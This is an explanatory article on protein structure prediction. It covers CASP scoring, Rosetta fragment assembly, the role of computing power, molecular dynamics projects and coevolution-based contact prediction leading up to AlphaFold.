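# Methods versus compute in protein structure prediction, from the early CASP rounds to AlphaFold and its successors

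## How is predicted protein structure scored, and what does the CASP record show?

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists have worked on for about half a century. Since 1994, a blind test called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has measured their progress every two years, using proteins whose structures are not yet public. Scores were nearly flat for about a decade after 2002 and began to climb in the mid-2010s. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind, came close to experimental accuracy. Over the same period, computers became much faster, sequence databases grew enormously and researchers invented new kinds of neural network. The field is therefore a good case for studying how much of a scientific advance came from ideas and how much from computing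 power. The answer depends on how progress is measured, and CASP's scoring is a good measure with some drawbacks.

### Chains, folds and known structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds, and the overall path of its backbone through space is its fold, or topology. The full structure also includes the position of every atom. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), CASP chair John Moult gives insulin and antibodies as examples and says that even tiny rearrangements of such molecules can be catastrophic for health.

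An experimental structure is a list of atomic coordinates that researchers infer from measurements, such as how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays, electron microscope images of frozen molecules (cryo-EM), or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data. Determining one protein's structure can take years, while reading its sequence is far cheaper. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reported about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, and 180 million sequences in the UniProt database, or roughly one structure per thousand sequences. A reliable way of computing the fold would fill this gap. Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein has some 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far too many for any computer to try.

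Predictors draw on both archives. If the PDB holds the structure of a related protein, they can use it as a template, a starting model to adjust. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that related proteins keep substantially the same fold even when their sequences have diverged almost beyond recognition. Much of the early work therefore went into finding more distant relatives.

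Sequences without known structures also help. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) places related sequences in rows so that matching positions share a column. The columns show which positions have changed little during evolution and which tend to change together. More sequences carry more information, but near-copies add very little, so researchers use an effective number of sequences. If 900 of an alignment's 1,000 sequences are near-duplicates of one another and the other 100 are all distinct, the 900 count as one and the effective number is about 101.

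### How a CASP round works

CASP grew out of distrust of new prediction methods. In the early 1990s, several seemed to succeed, but their successes did not carry over to real use. Lupas and colleagues write that some may have been "postdictions", predictions of structures that the predictors already knew. In 1994, Moult and other scientists responded with a test in which nobody could know the structures in advance.

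At the start of each CASP round, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not yet released. They post the amino acid sequences of these targets from about May to August. Automatic servers have 72 hours to return models, and other groups usually have three weeks. Each team can submit up to five models per target.

The organisers then divide the larger proteins into domains, compact units that they can score separately. In 2020, 52 experimental structures of proteins and complexes yielded 68 single-chain targets, which became 96 scored units (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, compare the models with the experimental structures. CASP's rules bar them from competing in the part they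 judge (CASP, 2026). All the models become public, and a conference and a special issue of the journal *Proteins* follow.

In the 2020 round, the assessors noticed that "group 427" was submitting astonishingly good models, and one of them remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, had X-ray data on a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to determine its structure from them, so there was no answer to leak. Group 427's models were good enough to solve the structure. The group turned out to be AlphaFold 2.

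CASP sorts its targets into template-based modelling, for proteins with a recognisable relative of known structure in the PDB, and free modelling, for proteins without one. Free modelling is more informative about the history of methods, because a predictor cannot get far by copying a known structure. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a recently solved PDB structure picked at random will on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets, even the template-based ones.

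### GDT_TS

The main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), dates from the third round in 1998. It looks at one atom per residue, the alpha carbon on the backbone. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and searches for a good fit. It then counts the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom). The score is the plain average of the four percentages:

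GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a model of an invented 100-residue protein places 40 residues within 1 Å of their correct positions, 62 within 2 Å, 80 within 4 Å and 94 within 8 Å. The score is (40 + 62 + 80 + 94) / 4 = 69. The counts are cumulative, so a residue within 1 Å gets full credit, one 3 Å away gets half, and one more than 8 Å away gets none.

The six worst residues therefore lower the score by the same amount whether they are 9 Å or 30 Å out of place. The score was designed this way to avoid a problem with the older measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. Six residues 30 Å out of place would alone push the RMSD above 7 Å and make a mostly good model look worthless.

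Lupas and colleagues give a very rough guide to the scores. A model scoring around 20 is largely random, one around 50 has the right overall topology, and one around 70 has an accurate topology both globally and locally. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct, and above 95, a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

Averaging hides how the errors are distributed. A model with every residue 3 Å out scores 50, and so does a model with half its residues perfect and the other half more than 8 Å out. The difference matters a great deal to a biologist interested in one active site. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi made this complaint about global scores in general. He also replotted the 2018 results on GDT_HA, a stricter version that halves all four cutoffs, and the field looked much further from a solution. If 15 residues of the invented protein lie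 within 0.5 Å, the model that scored 69 has a GDT_HA of (15 + 40 + 62 + 80) / 4, or about 49.

### The scores by round

Comparable figures for free modelling do not go back very far. The best-known chart is DeepMind's, which shows the best team's median score in each round since CASP7 in 2006. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) also charts these scores, and Our World in Data (2022) used a digitising tool to extract its data from that chart, so the early values in circulation were read off a chart. They also rest on few proteins, with only 30 free-modelling domains in CASP9 and 20 in CASP10.

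The figures are more reliable from 2016 onward. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best scores on the hardest targets in 2016 and 2018, DeepMind gives its own median scores for 2020, and CASP publishes the average score of the best models that any team submitted. The only figures for the early rounds come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. They are medians over all targets, including easy ones, and are best treated as approximate.

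| Round | Free modelling: best team, median GDT_TS | Free modelling: best model from any team, average GDT_TS | All targets: best team, median GDT_TS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASP1 (1994) | – | – | 47 |
| CASP5 (2002) | – | – | about 60 |
| CASP12 (2016) | about 40 | 52.9 | – |
| CASP13 (2018) | just under 60 | 65.7 | – |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87.0 | – | 92.4 |

Free-modelling predictions were essentially random in 1994 and improved over the next few rounds, but overall progress largely stopped after 2002. Accounts differ on when it resumed, probably mainly because they use different measures. Lupas and colleagues date the resumption to CASP12. AlQuraishi, who tracked the average score of the top groups on free-modelling targets, saw the first signs of progress at CASP11 and a substantial advance at CASP12. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods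 of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, looked at the best models across the whole range of difficulty and found very limited overall improvement in most of the recent rounds before CASP13.

The field still made some progress during the flat stretch. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that automatic servers were catching up with human teams and that models were improving on the single best template.

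PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* reports that average CASP "precision" stayed around 20% for decades. That figure doesn't fit the GDT_TS record, but it does match the precision of contact prediction, a separate CASP category in which teams predict which pairs of residues touch. The two measures have probably been confused.

The two free-modelling columns show different gains between 2016 and 2018. The best team's median rose by almost 20 points, while the average of the best models from any team rose by 13. The second measure uses the best model for each protein, chosen afterwards from around a hundred groups, so it starts higher and has less room to grow. The size of the gain to be divided among causes therefore depends on the column used. By 2020 the choice hardly mattered, since another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

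Each CASP round uses new target proteins, so a change in average scores may partly reflect a change in the targets. AlQuraishi called his own use of average scores across rounds problematic for this reason. The problem is smaller for the most recent jumps. Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked the free-modelling targets of CASP11, 12 and 13 and found only very small differences in average difficulty. The CASP12 and CASP13 targets were also almost equally similar to known structures. No similar check covers a comparison between 1998 and 2018.

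The categories have also changed. In 2018 there were two main classes with a grey area between them. In 2020 there were four, which the organisers already described as "no longer very relevant" because the best models were nearly as good without a template as with one. Which team ranks best also depends on the scoring method. According to CASP's *Free Modeling (FM) category*, the CASP11 free-modelling assessors combined six measures, including GDT_TS. The rankings for the early rounds in CASP's *TS Analysis* use z-scores, which measure how far a group stands above or below the other entrants, not how good its predictions were. AlQuraishi notes that the top-ranked group does not always have the highest average GDT_TS, as in CASP10.

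Experimental structures contain errors, so a score of 100 is very unlikely, and the trend lines of earlier rounds suggested a practical limit of about 90. Scores for about two thirds of the 2020 targets passed that limit. Scores this high partly reflect the quality of the experimental data. Most of the hardest targets that year came from NMR, cryo-EM or low-resolution X-ray work, whereas 90% of the easiest came from higher-resolution X-ray data. In the CASP14 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether the best models were slightly less accurate on hard proteins or the reference structures were. For one NMR target, the best models fitted the raw measurements better than the official structure did. A difference of a few points therefore means much less near the top of the scale than in the middle, which makes the plateau that CASP reports for its 2024 round harder to interpret.

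### Method, compute and data

Three inputs could have changed these scores. *Method* means a model's architecture, how it represents data and how it is trained. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Data* means the known structures in the PDB and the much larger number of protein sequences without known structures. CASP results show only the combined effect of all three, because teams change them all between the biennial rounds. To separate the effects cleanly, one would rerun an old program on new hardware with the old databases, then with the new ones, and so on through the combinations.

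Training compute is used to fit a model's parameters in the final training run, while inference compute is used to produce predictions, including any repeated sampling. The two are easy to confuse. The Guinness entry, for example, states that AlphaFold takes a few weeks on 16 of Google's TPU chips "to determine an answer", but according to DeepMind, the few weeks were for training and a structure took days. Older programs that searched for a low-energy shape had few parameters to fit, so nearly all of their compute was inference, and comparing their training runs with a neural network's would make little sense.

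The compute used in failed experiments is harder to see. AlQuraishi says DeepMind's 2018 team tried more complicated ways of assembling a protein, then switched halfway through the contest when it found that a simple minimisation worked well enough. He thought the team would probably not have found its simple final ideas without the people and machines to test so many others quickly. A FLOP count for the final training run omits those earlier experiments, so their contribution is credited to method instead of compute.

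## Why did faster computers help so little before 2012?

Computers became much faster during the years when CASP scores were flat. Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, estimated that processing power doubled about every two years. At that rate, it grew about 32-fold between CASP5 in 2002 and CASP10 in 2012. This probably helped so little mainly because the leading programs used the extra compute to repeat a random search. For many proteins, the chance of success per attempt was so small that 32 times as many attempts made little difference. Flaws in how the programs scored their models also contributed.

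### Prediction as energy minimisation

The approach goes back to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, whose group showed in the early 1960s that an unfolded enzyme can refold by itself. He hypothesised that a protein's native (natural) structure is the one with the lowest free energy, a measure of stability that depends on the forces between atoms and on the disorder of the chain and the surrounding water. There are exceptions, but where the hypothesis holds, prediction becomes an optimisation problem. Researchers write an energy function (or force field), which assigns an energy to any arrangement of the atoms, then search for the arrangement with the lowest energy.

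Levinthal's estimate of the number of shapes a protein could take shows why searching for the right one is hard. Even if each residue of a 100-residue chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need more than 10²⁸ years. Yet some proteins fold in microseconds. Dill and MacCallum explain this with a funnel-shaped energy landscape, in which small random steps lead mostly downhill towards the native structure. The idea had not yet improved computer searches, because a landscape that is smooth overall can still be rough at the scale a program searches.

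A program can therefore fail either by never trying a shape close to the native one, or by trying one but giving a wrong shape a lower energy. Once the experimental structure is known, researchers can tell which happened by having the program optimise the native structure and comparing its energy with that of the lowest-energy model from the blind search. If the native structure has the lower energy, the search missed it. If the wrong model does, the energy function is inaccurate and more searching won't help.

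The two problems are connected because a more realistic energy function also makes the landscape more rugged, and so harder to search (Bradley, Misura and Baker, 2005, *Toward High-Resolution de Novo Structure Prediction for Small Proteins*).

### Fragment assembly in Rosetta

Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, reduced the search by building models out of pieces of known structures. This technique, fragment assembly, was one of the most successful for free modelling. It works roughly as follows:

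1. For each stretch of three or nine residues in the target, the program collects fragments from the PDB, which are short pieces of known structures with a similar local sequence. Each fragment supplies a set of backbone angles that a real protein has used.
2. Starting from a fully extended chain, the program picks a stretch at random and gives it the angles of one of its fragments. The rest of the chain swings round accordingly.
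3. A coarse energy function, which leaves out most side-chain detail, scores the new shape. *Rapid sampling of local minima in protein energy surface and effective reduction* describes ten terms in the full version, covering such things as repulsion, the surroundings each residue prefers, the packing of helices and strands, and compactness.
4. If the energy fell, the program keeps the change. If it rose by ΔE, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is an adjustable "temperature". With T set to 2, a rise of 2 survives 37% of the time and a rise of 10 less than 1%. This rule, the Metropolis criterion, lets the chain climb out of shallow dead ends. After many such swaps, the run ends with one rough model.
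5. Refinement adds all the side-chain atoms and switches to a detailed energy function based on close packing, hydrogen bonds and the cost of removing atoms from water. Each move nudges a few backbone angles, repacks the side chains and then slides to the nearest energy minimum.
6. The program repeats the whole search many times with new random numbers. The researchers group the low-energy models into clusters of similar shapes and choose their predictions from the largest clusters.

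Extra compute mostly allows more runs. It does not improve the fragments, which depend on the PDB, or the energy function, which depends on the people who write it. If one run has a probability p of ending near the native structure, then N runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and a team needs about 1/p runs. Doubling the compute therefore halves the smallest p that a team can handle. But if a protein has one more awkward local detail than an otherwise similar protein, and random runs get that detail right 1% of the time, it needs about 100 times as many runs, a larger increase than a decade of faster processors would provide.

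### What Rosetta did with more compute

Rosetta's best early result came in CASP6 in 2004, on the 70-residue target T281. Bradley and colleagues' model had an RMSD of 1.6 Å from the crystal structure, and they called it perhaps the most accurate blind prediction without a template in CASP's history.

Related sequences contributed as much to this result as compute did. Rosetta packed the helices on both sides of a sheet when the team folded the target's own sequence. Folding related proteins also produced the correct arrangement, with all the helices on one side. The target has several water-avoiding residues on the exposed face of its sheet, which may be why the coarse search had rejected that arrangement. The team mapped the relatives' models back onto the target sequence, refined them, and submitted the lowest-energy member of the largest cluster.

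Bradley and colleagues then tried the method on 16 small proteins of 49 to 88 residues. In the first of two rounds, they generated 20,000 to 30,000 refined models for each protein. Each prediction took about 150 days of processor time. For five of the 16, the lowest-energy model from one of the rounds was within 1.5 Å of the native structure. The team attributed ten of the eleven failures to inadequate searching, and expected large proteins to need orders of magnitude more computing power.

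A volunteer network, Rosetta@home, soon provided much more computing power. It actually predicted structures, and it suited the method well because the runs are independent. According to *Better together*, it was first released in 2005, so it played no part in the T281 prediction. By 2009 it had over 150,000 computers, about half of them available at any time.

Kim, Blum and colleagues (2009), in *Sampling Bottlenecks in De novo Protein Structure Prediction*, used the network to ask how much more compute the problem needed. They reasoned that if the answer was ten times more, bigger machines might solve it, but if it was a million times more, they would not. They ran Rosetta on 32 small proteins, this time without help from related sequences:

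| Outcome | Proteins |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest-energy model within about 2 Å of the native structure | 9 |
| Native structure had a lower energy than the models, but the search did not reach it | 17 |
| A wrong model had a lower energy than the native structure | 6 |

The nine successes differed enormously in difficulty. One took 14 runs and another took nearly three million. In the hard cases, Kim and colleagues usually found one to three "linchpin" features that random runs almost never got right, such as the backbone angle at a single residue. They used these to estimate the number of runs that an unsolved protein would need. For a ribosomal protein called L7/L12, the three linchpins should occur together in 3.6 of every million runs. When the team forced Rosetta to include them, a run reached the native structure with probability 0.000472. The product is

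0.0000036 × 0.000472 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹

or one success in about 588 million runs. A second protein would need about 54 million.

Kim and colleagues considered this infeasible by brute force, but the compute required was not absurdly large. *Prospects for de novo phasing with de novo protein models* reports that refining one 100-residue model takes about an hour, nearly twice as long as the initial search, so a complete run takes around an hour and a half. At that rate, 588 million runs would occupy the available half of Rosetta@home for about 16 months. That is a long time for one small protein, but 32 times as much compute would reduce it to about two weeks.

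However, these proteins were favourable cases, because the team chose only ones for which Rosetta could already produce some model within 4 Å, and left out larger domains with complex folds and proteins made entirely of strands. The diagnosis of "too little search" is also uncertain. It is based on the native structure having a lower energy than every wrong model found so far, but a longer search may find wrong models with still lower energies. More runs generally brought the lowest-energy model closer to the native structure for only nine of the 17 under-searched proteins.

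### Machines for studying folding

Most of the other large computing projects of the period studied how a protein folds, including the route, the speed and the intermediate shapes, whereas CASP entrants have to predict only the final structure. The projects' main tool was molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the forces on all the atoms, updates their positions for a time step of a few femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond) and repeats. A simulated millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps, and each step depends on the one before, so one long simulation is hard to divide among many computers.

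Folding@home, which the chemist Vijay Pande started at Stanford in 2000, got round this by using many short, independent simulations that volunteers could run at home. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* says it was founded to understand how proteins fold. By 2012, the project had an average of 200,000 donated processors available at any one time and had produced some of the first simulations to predict folding rates accurately. In March 2020 it passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, several times the speed of the fastest supercomputer, as Williams reported in *Crowdsourced Protein Simulation Exceeds Supercomputers’ Power*.

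IBM announced its Blue Gene project in 1999. *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) described a $100 million plan to build a supercomputer by 2005 that would simulate protein folding. IBM Research (2005) listed a simulation of the protein lambda repressor that ran 256 copies on 8,192 nodes of the machine, and Swope (2008) compared such simulations with laboratory experiments. The comparison used an 80-residue version of the protein that a university laboratory had designed to fold in under ten microseconds. Blue Gene's larger legacy was in computing, and by the time of Pitera's retrospective, *Protein Folding and the Blue Gene Project* (2010), it had become a line of general supercomputers used around the world.

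The most impressive folding results came from Anton, a computer that D. E. Shaw Research in New York built solely for molecular dynamics. Previously, the longest published simulation of a protein with every atom included had covered 10 microseconds and taken more than three months on a supercomputer. *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010) reported a simulation covering one millisecond. John Jumper, who later presented AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, was a co-author.

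A year later, in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) simulated 12 proteins for about 8 milliseconds in total and watched them fold or unfold more than 400 times. For eight of the 12, the typical folded shape was within 2 Å of the experimental structure. This is good evidence that a physical energy function and enough compute can find native structures without fragments or templates. But the proteins had only 10 to 80 residues and belonged to the minority that fold very quickly. The team also replaced one of its original choices with a relative because the original was unstable in its native shape.

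The flat CASP record is therefore weaker evidence against compute than it first appears, since the biggest machines were mostly used for something else. Successful CASP methods in 2012 all relied on resemblance to known sequences and structures. The earlier gains, from 1994 to 2002, had also come largely from using known sequences and structures. Dill and MacCallum attribute these gains to the growth of the PDB from about 1,600 to 19,000 structures, better tools for finding distant relatives, and fragment assembly. Lupas and colleagues add that physics-based methods had some impressive successes on small targets in those rounds but did not scale to larger ones.

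### Energy errors and the problem of refinement

Energy functions were easiest to test on molecules so small that the search was unlikely to fail. *Four Small Puzzles That Rosetta Doesn't Solve* (Das, 2011) tested Rosetta on a 20-residue miniature protein, a 13-residue snail toxin, a short protein loop and a piece of RNA with four residues to build. In all four cases, Rosetta gave a wrong model a lower energy than the optimised experimental structure, and different search methods often produced much the same wrong model. For the miniature protein, generating up to a million models instead of 20,000 did not give significantly lower energies. Das suspected that similar flaws in the energy function had gone unnoticed in larger proteins because the search usually failed before they could show.

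These errors were in fine detail, however. The model of the miniature protein that Rosetta ranked best was only about 2 Å off, with its central side chain turned the wrong way. Errors of that size lower GDT_TS, but far less than a wrong fold does. For the hard free-modelling targets, where the best models often had the wrong topology, insufficient search was probably the larger problem.

The two explanations are hardest to separate in refinement, the last step from a roughly correct model to an atomically accurate one. In *Progress and Challenges in High-Resolution Refinement of Protein Structure Models*, Misura and Baker (2005) treated refinement as a test of both explanations at once and considered its success until then limited.

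Compute was arguably still the limit here. Bradley and colleagues' near-atomic models depended on refining tens of thousands of starting points, because refinement works only if it begins close to the answer. *The Roles of Entropy and Kinetics in Structure Prediction* puts the necessary distance at about 3 Å. In the two proteins examined there, Rosetta's detailed energy function gave the native structure the best score, but so few shapes lie near it that a random search at Rosetta's usual temperature spends most of its time elsewhere. More starting points raise the chance that one is close enough to refine.

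The most direct test, *Refinement of protein structure homology models via long, all‐atom molecular dynamics simulations* (2012), simulated 24 proteins from CASP's refinement category for at least 100 microseconds each, over 100 times longer than earlier attempts. In most cases, the models drifted away from the native structure, even though the force field had already folded a varied set of fast-folding proteins. Simulations that started from the native structure suggested that the force field was the main limit. Keeping the simulation close to its starting model helped a little, but only to about the level of the leading alternatives.

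That result holds for the force field of the time. Six years later, *Experimental accuracy in protein structure refinement via molecular dynamics simulations* examined eight cases and found that the native structure had the lowest free energy in every one, but that a rough energy landscape hindered the search for it. So compute could become the limit again once the energy function improved. Relatedly, Dill and MacCallum note that longer simulations require more accurate force fields.

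A little information about the answer helped far more than faster hardware. When Kim and colleagues forced Rosetta to use the correct range of backbone angles and the correct helix, strand or loop assignment at every residue, the lowest-energy model came within 3 Å for 29 of the 32 proteins. For L7/L12, fixing just the three linchpins cut the required runs almost 280,000-fold, equivalent to about 18 doublings of computing power, or 36 years at one doubling every two years. One of those linchpins was a contact between residues 6 and 40. The team took it from the known structure, but a predictor with only a sequence would have to find such contacts some other way.

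## What did coevolution add, and how much of it was larger sequence databases?

Contacts like the one between residues 6 and 40 of L7/L12 can be inferred from a protein's relatives, because residues that touch tend to mutate together. Biologists proposed this in the 1990s, but it worked badly until about 2009, when researchers borrowed a model from statistical physics. On the same alignments, the new statistics gave about ten times as many usable contacts as a simple correlation measure. Over the next few years, refining the statistics further helped much less than comparing more relatives, and none of this work needed much computing power.

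### Why simple correlation fails

Suppose a large residue and a small one touch in the tightly packed core of a protein. If the small one mutates into something bulkier, the two no longer fit and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation that shrinks the large residue can restore the fit. Working versions of the protein therefore tend to have one large and one small residue at these positions, in either order, and rarely two large ones. The two positions are said to coevolve, and their columns in an MSA vary together.

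According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, the basic observation dates from the 1980s, and the idea of inferring structure from mutations dates from the 1990s. The idea then gave disappointing results for almost two decades. In *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12*, Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2018) write that these methods had improved little on the poor record of contact prediction up to CASP10 in 2012.

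Shared ancestry caused some of the trouble, since closely related species share many mutations whether or not the residues touch. Indirect correlation was probably the bigger problem. Suppose three positions in a protein family, A, B and C, each hold one of two amino acids, + or −, equally often. A touches B, B touches C, and each of these pairs matches in 90% of sequences. A and C are far apart, but they match whenever both agree with B (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both disagree with it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time. A pair elsewhere in the protein that touches but matches in only 75% of sequences would rank below this false contact.

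Researchers usually measured correlation with mutual information, which compares how often two amino acids appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

MIᵢⱼ = Σ fᵢⱼ(a,b) ln [fᵢⱼ(a,b) / (fᵢ(a) fⱼ(b))]

Here fᵢ(a) is the frequency of amino acid a in column i, fᵢⱼ(a,b) is the frequency of a in column i together with b in column j, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. The formula uses only two columns at a time, so it gives A and C a high score.

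With only three positions, holding B fixed removes the correlation between A and C. Among sequences with + at B, A is + 90% of the time whatever C is. In a real protein, any of a hundred other positions could make two positions correlate in this way, and no family has enough sequences to sort them by every combination, so the analysis needs a model of all the positions at once.

### Direct coupling analysis

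Direct coupling analysis (DCA) fits a single probability distribution, the Potts model, to the whole family. It gives a sequence A₁ … A_L of length L the probability

P(A₁, …, A_L) = (1/Z) exp[Σᵢ hᵢ(Aᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ eᵢⱼ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)]

The single-site term hᵢ describes how strongly position i favours each amino acid. The pair term eᵢⱼ, called the coupling, describes how well two particular amino acids go together at positions i and j. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fitted model has to reproduce the observed frequency of every amino acid in each column and of every amino acid pair in any two columns. Of the many distributions that could do this, the Potts form has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those frequencies. In the invented family, couplings between A and B and between B and C are enough to produce the 82% match between A and C, so the model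 needs no coupling between them.

According to *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (Marks, Colwell and colleagues, 2011), Lapedes and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy approach to proteins in 1999, and Weigt and colleagues turned it into a working algorithm in 2009. The model is hard to fit because its normalizing constant, Z, is a sum over every possible sequence. With alignment gaps counted as a 21st amino acid, Z has 21ᴸ terms for a protein of length L. The couplings are also hard to estimate because a 100-residue protein has 4,950 pairs of positions with 400 free values each, or nearly two million values, and a large family may supply only a few thousand distinct sequences.

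Weigt's algorithm, message passing, adjusted the couplings step by step and took about two days on a desktop computer for 70 columns. The mean-field version that Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, which brings two days down to three minutes or less. It treats the couplings as weak, and the whole calculation then reduces to inverting one matrix:

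e = −C⁻¹

where C contains the covariances, fᵢⱼ(a,b) − fᵢ(a)fⱼ(b). If + counts as 1 and − as −1, the invented family gives:

| Pair | Touching? | Covariance | Coupling after inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | Yes | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| B–C | Yes | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| A–C | No | 0.64 | 0 |

The approximation is crude, since the table's value for the coupling between A and B is twice the exact value of 1.1. But the false contact still drops to zero, and only the ranking matters for finding contacts. With real data, the matrix usually has no inverse because many amino acid pairs never occur. Morcos and colleagues therefore added artificial counts, spread evenly over all the amino acids, with as much total weight as the real sequences.

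Other groups soon found better approximations. PSICOV, which David Jones's group at University College London published in 2012, also estimates an inverse covariance matrix but favours solutions in which most entries are zero, since most pairs of residues do not touch. Pseudolikelihood methods, such as GREMLIN and CCMpred, avoid computing Z. They choose the couplings that make each residue as probable as possible given the rest of its sequence, so each normalising sum covers only 21 alternatives.

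Each pair of positions now has a block of couplings, which must be reduced to one number before the pairs can be ranked. Morcos and colleagues used direct information, the mutual information that two columns would have if only their own coupling linked them. Another common choice is the square root of the sum of the squared couplings in the block. As Quinn explains in *Predicting and designing proteins (2)*, researchers then subtract a background correction, because some noisy positions score highly with almost every other position. They also discard pairs that are close together along the chain, and take the highest-scoring remaining pairs as predicted contacts.

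Near-duplicate sequences would distort all these frequencies, so each sequence a gets a weight of 1/mₐ, where mₐ is the number of sequences more than 80% identical to it, counting itself. The effective number of sequences is the sum of these weights:

M_eff = Σₐ 1/mₐ

In the families that Morcos and colleagues studied, M_eff was typically a third to a half of the raw count. Other studies use different thresholds, and some divide the result by the protein's length or its square root, so effective numbers often can't be compared across papers.

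### The founding results, 2009 to 2012

Weigt's team began with the proteins of a bacterial signalling system because databases already held thousands of their sequences. The ten highest-ranked residue pairs between the partner proteins were all true contacts, and they later helped predict how the two proteins fit together, with an accuracy of 3 Å.

Morcos and colleagues tested the faster version of DCA on 131 families, nearly all bacterial, each with more than 1,000 effective sequences. They counted a pair as a contact if any of its atoms came within 8 Å of each other. On average, 84% of the 20 top-ranked pairs were contacts. Accuracy falls as lower-ranked pairs are included, so they also counted how many pairs they could include before it dropped below 70%. The median was 52 for DCA, 25 for the previous best method, which was Bayesian, and 5 for mutual information. All three used existing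 sequences, so the difference is due to the statistics alone.

Some of the apparent errors were contacts between copies of the same protein. In a bacterial protein that forms a ring of seven copies, three of the top 20 pairs were far apart within one copy but within 5 Å of each other across the boundary between neighbouring copies.

Marks and colleagues then tried to fold proteins from predicted contacts, without templates or fragments. Their method, EVfold, works as follows:

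1. It takes the highest-ranked pairs and removes any that conflict with the helices and strands predicted from the sequence.
2. It turns each remaining pair into limits on the distance between the two residues.
3. Starting from an extended chain, it calculates coordinates that satisfy as many of the limits as possible. The algorithm is a standard one for solving structures from NMR data.
4. A short molecular dynamics run, heated and then slowly cooled, gives the model realistic geometry.
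5. It repeats this with different numbers of contacts to make 400 to 560 models, discards knotted ones and ranks the rest by whether their helices and strands twist the right way. Distances alone cannot distinguish a structure from its mirror image.

The test set had 15 proteins of 48 to 258 residues. For 12 of them, the top-ranked model was within 2.7 to 4.8 Å of the experimental structure over at least three quarters of the chain. These figures leave out the worst-fitting residues, so they somewhat understate the models' errors. The model of an RNA-binding domain had an error of 2.9 Å over 67 of 71 residues and a GDT_TS of 54.6, which means its topology was right but its details were not accurate. The best result was for Ras, a signalling protein involved in cancer, at 3.5 Å over all 161 residues. Marks and colleagues knew of no other method that could match this without a template for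 a protein of that size.

EVfold needed only about 0.5 to 0.75 contacts per residue, and it could work even when 30 to 50% of them were wrong. But when the team used contacts from mutual information in the same procedure, it did not get a reasonable structure for any family it tried.

The largest of these early folding tests used PSICOV. According to the summary in *Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction* (de Oliveira, Shi and Deane, 2016), more than half of PSICOV's top long-range predictions were correct across 150 proteins, and a fragment-assembly program used these predictions to build accurate models of 100 of the proteins.

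### Slow progress at CASP

The blind tests were much less impressive at first. CASP judges contact predictions by precision, the share of predicted contacts that are correct. The usual figure covers the top L/5 long-range predictions, which for a 150-residue protein means the 30 best-ranked pairs at least 24 positions apart. Schaarschmidt and colleagues give these averages for the best group on free-modelling targets:

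| Round | Best average precision |
| --- | --- |
| CASP10 (2012) | about 21% |
| CASP11 (2014) | 27% |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% |

The slow start was mainly due to a lack of related sequences. The CASP11 winner was a server built around MetaPSICOV, which combines three coevolution methods with other sequence features in a small neural network (Jones, Singh and colleagues, 2014). Kosciolek and Jones (2015), in *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning*, report that the 40 CASP11 domains had a median of about 40 effective sequences, whereas Morcos and colleagues had required more than 1,000. AlQuraishi gives the same explanation in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, saying that most of the CASP11 targets had alignments too shallow for the new methods to work well. Large families are probably also more likely to include a protein of known structure, which would exclude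 them from free modelling.

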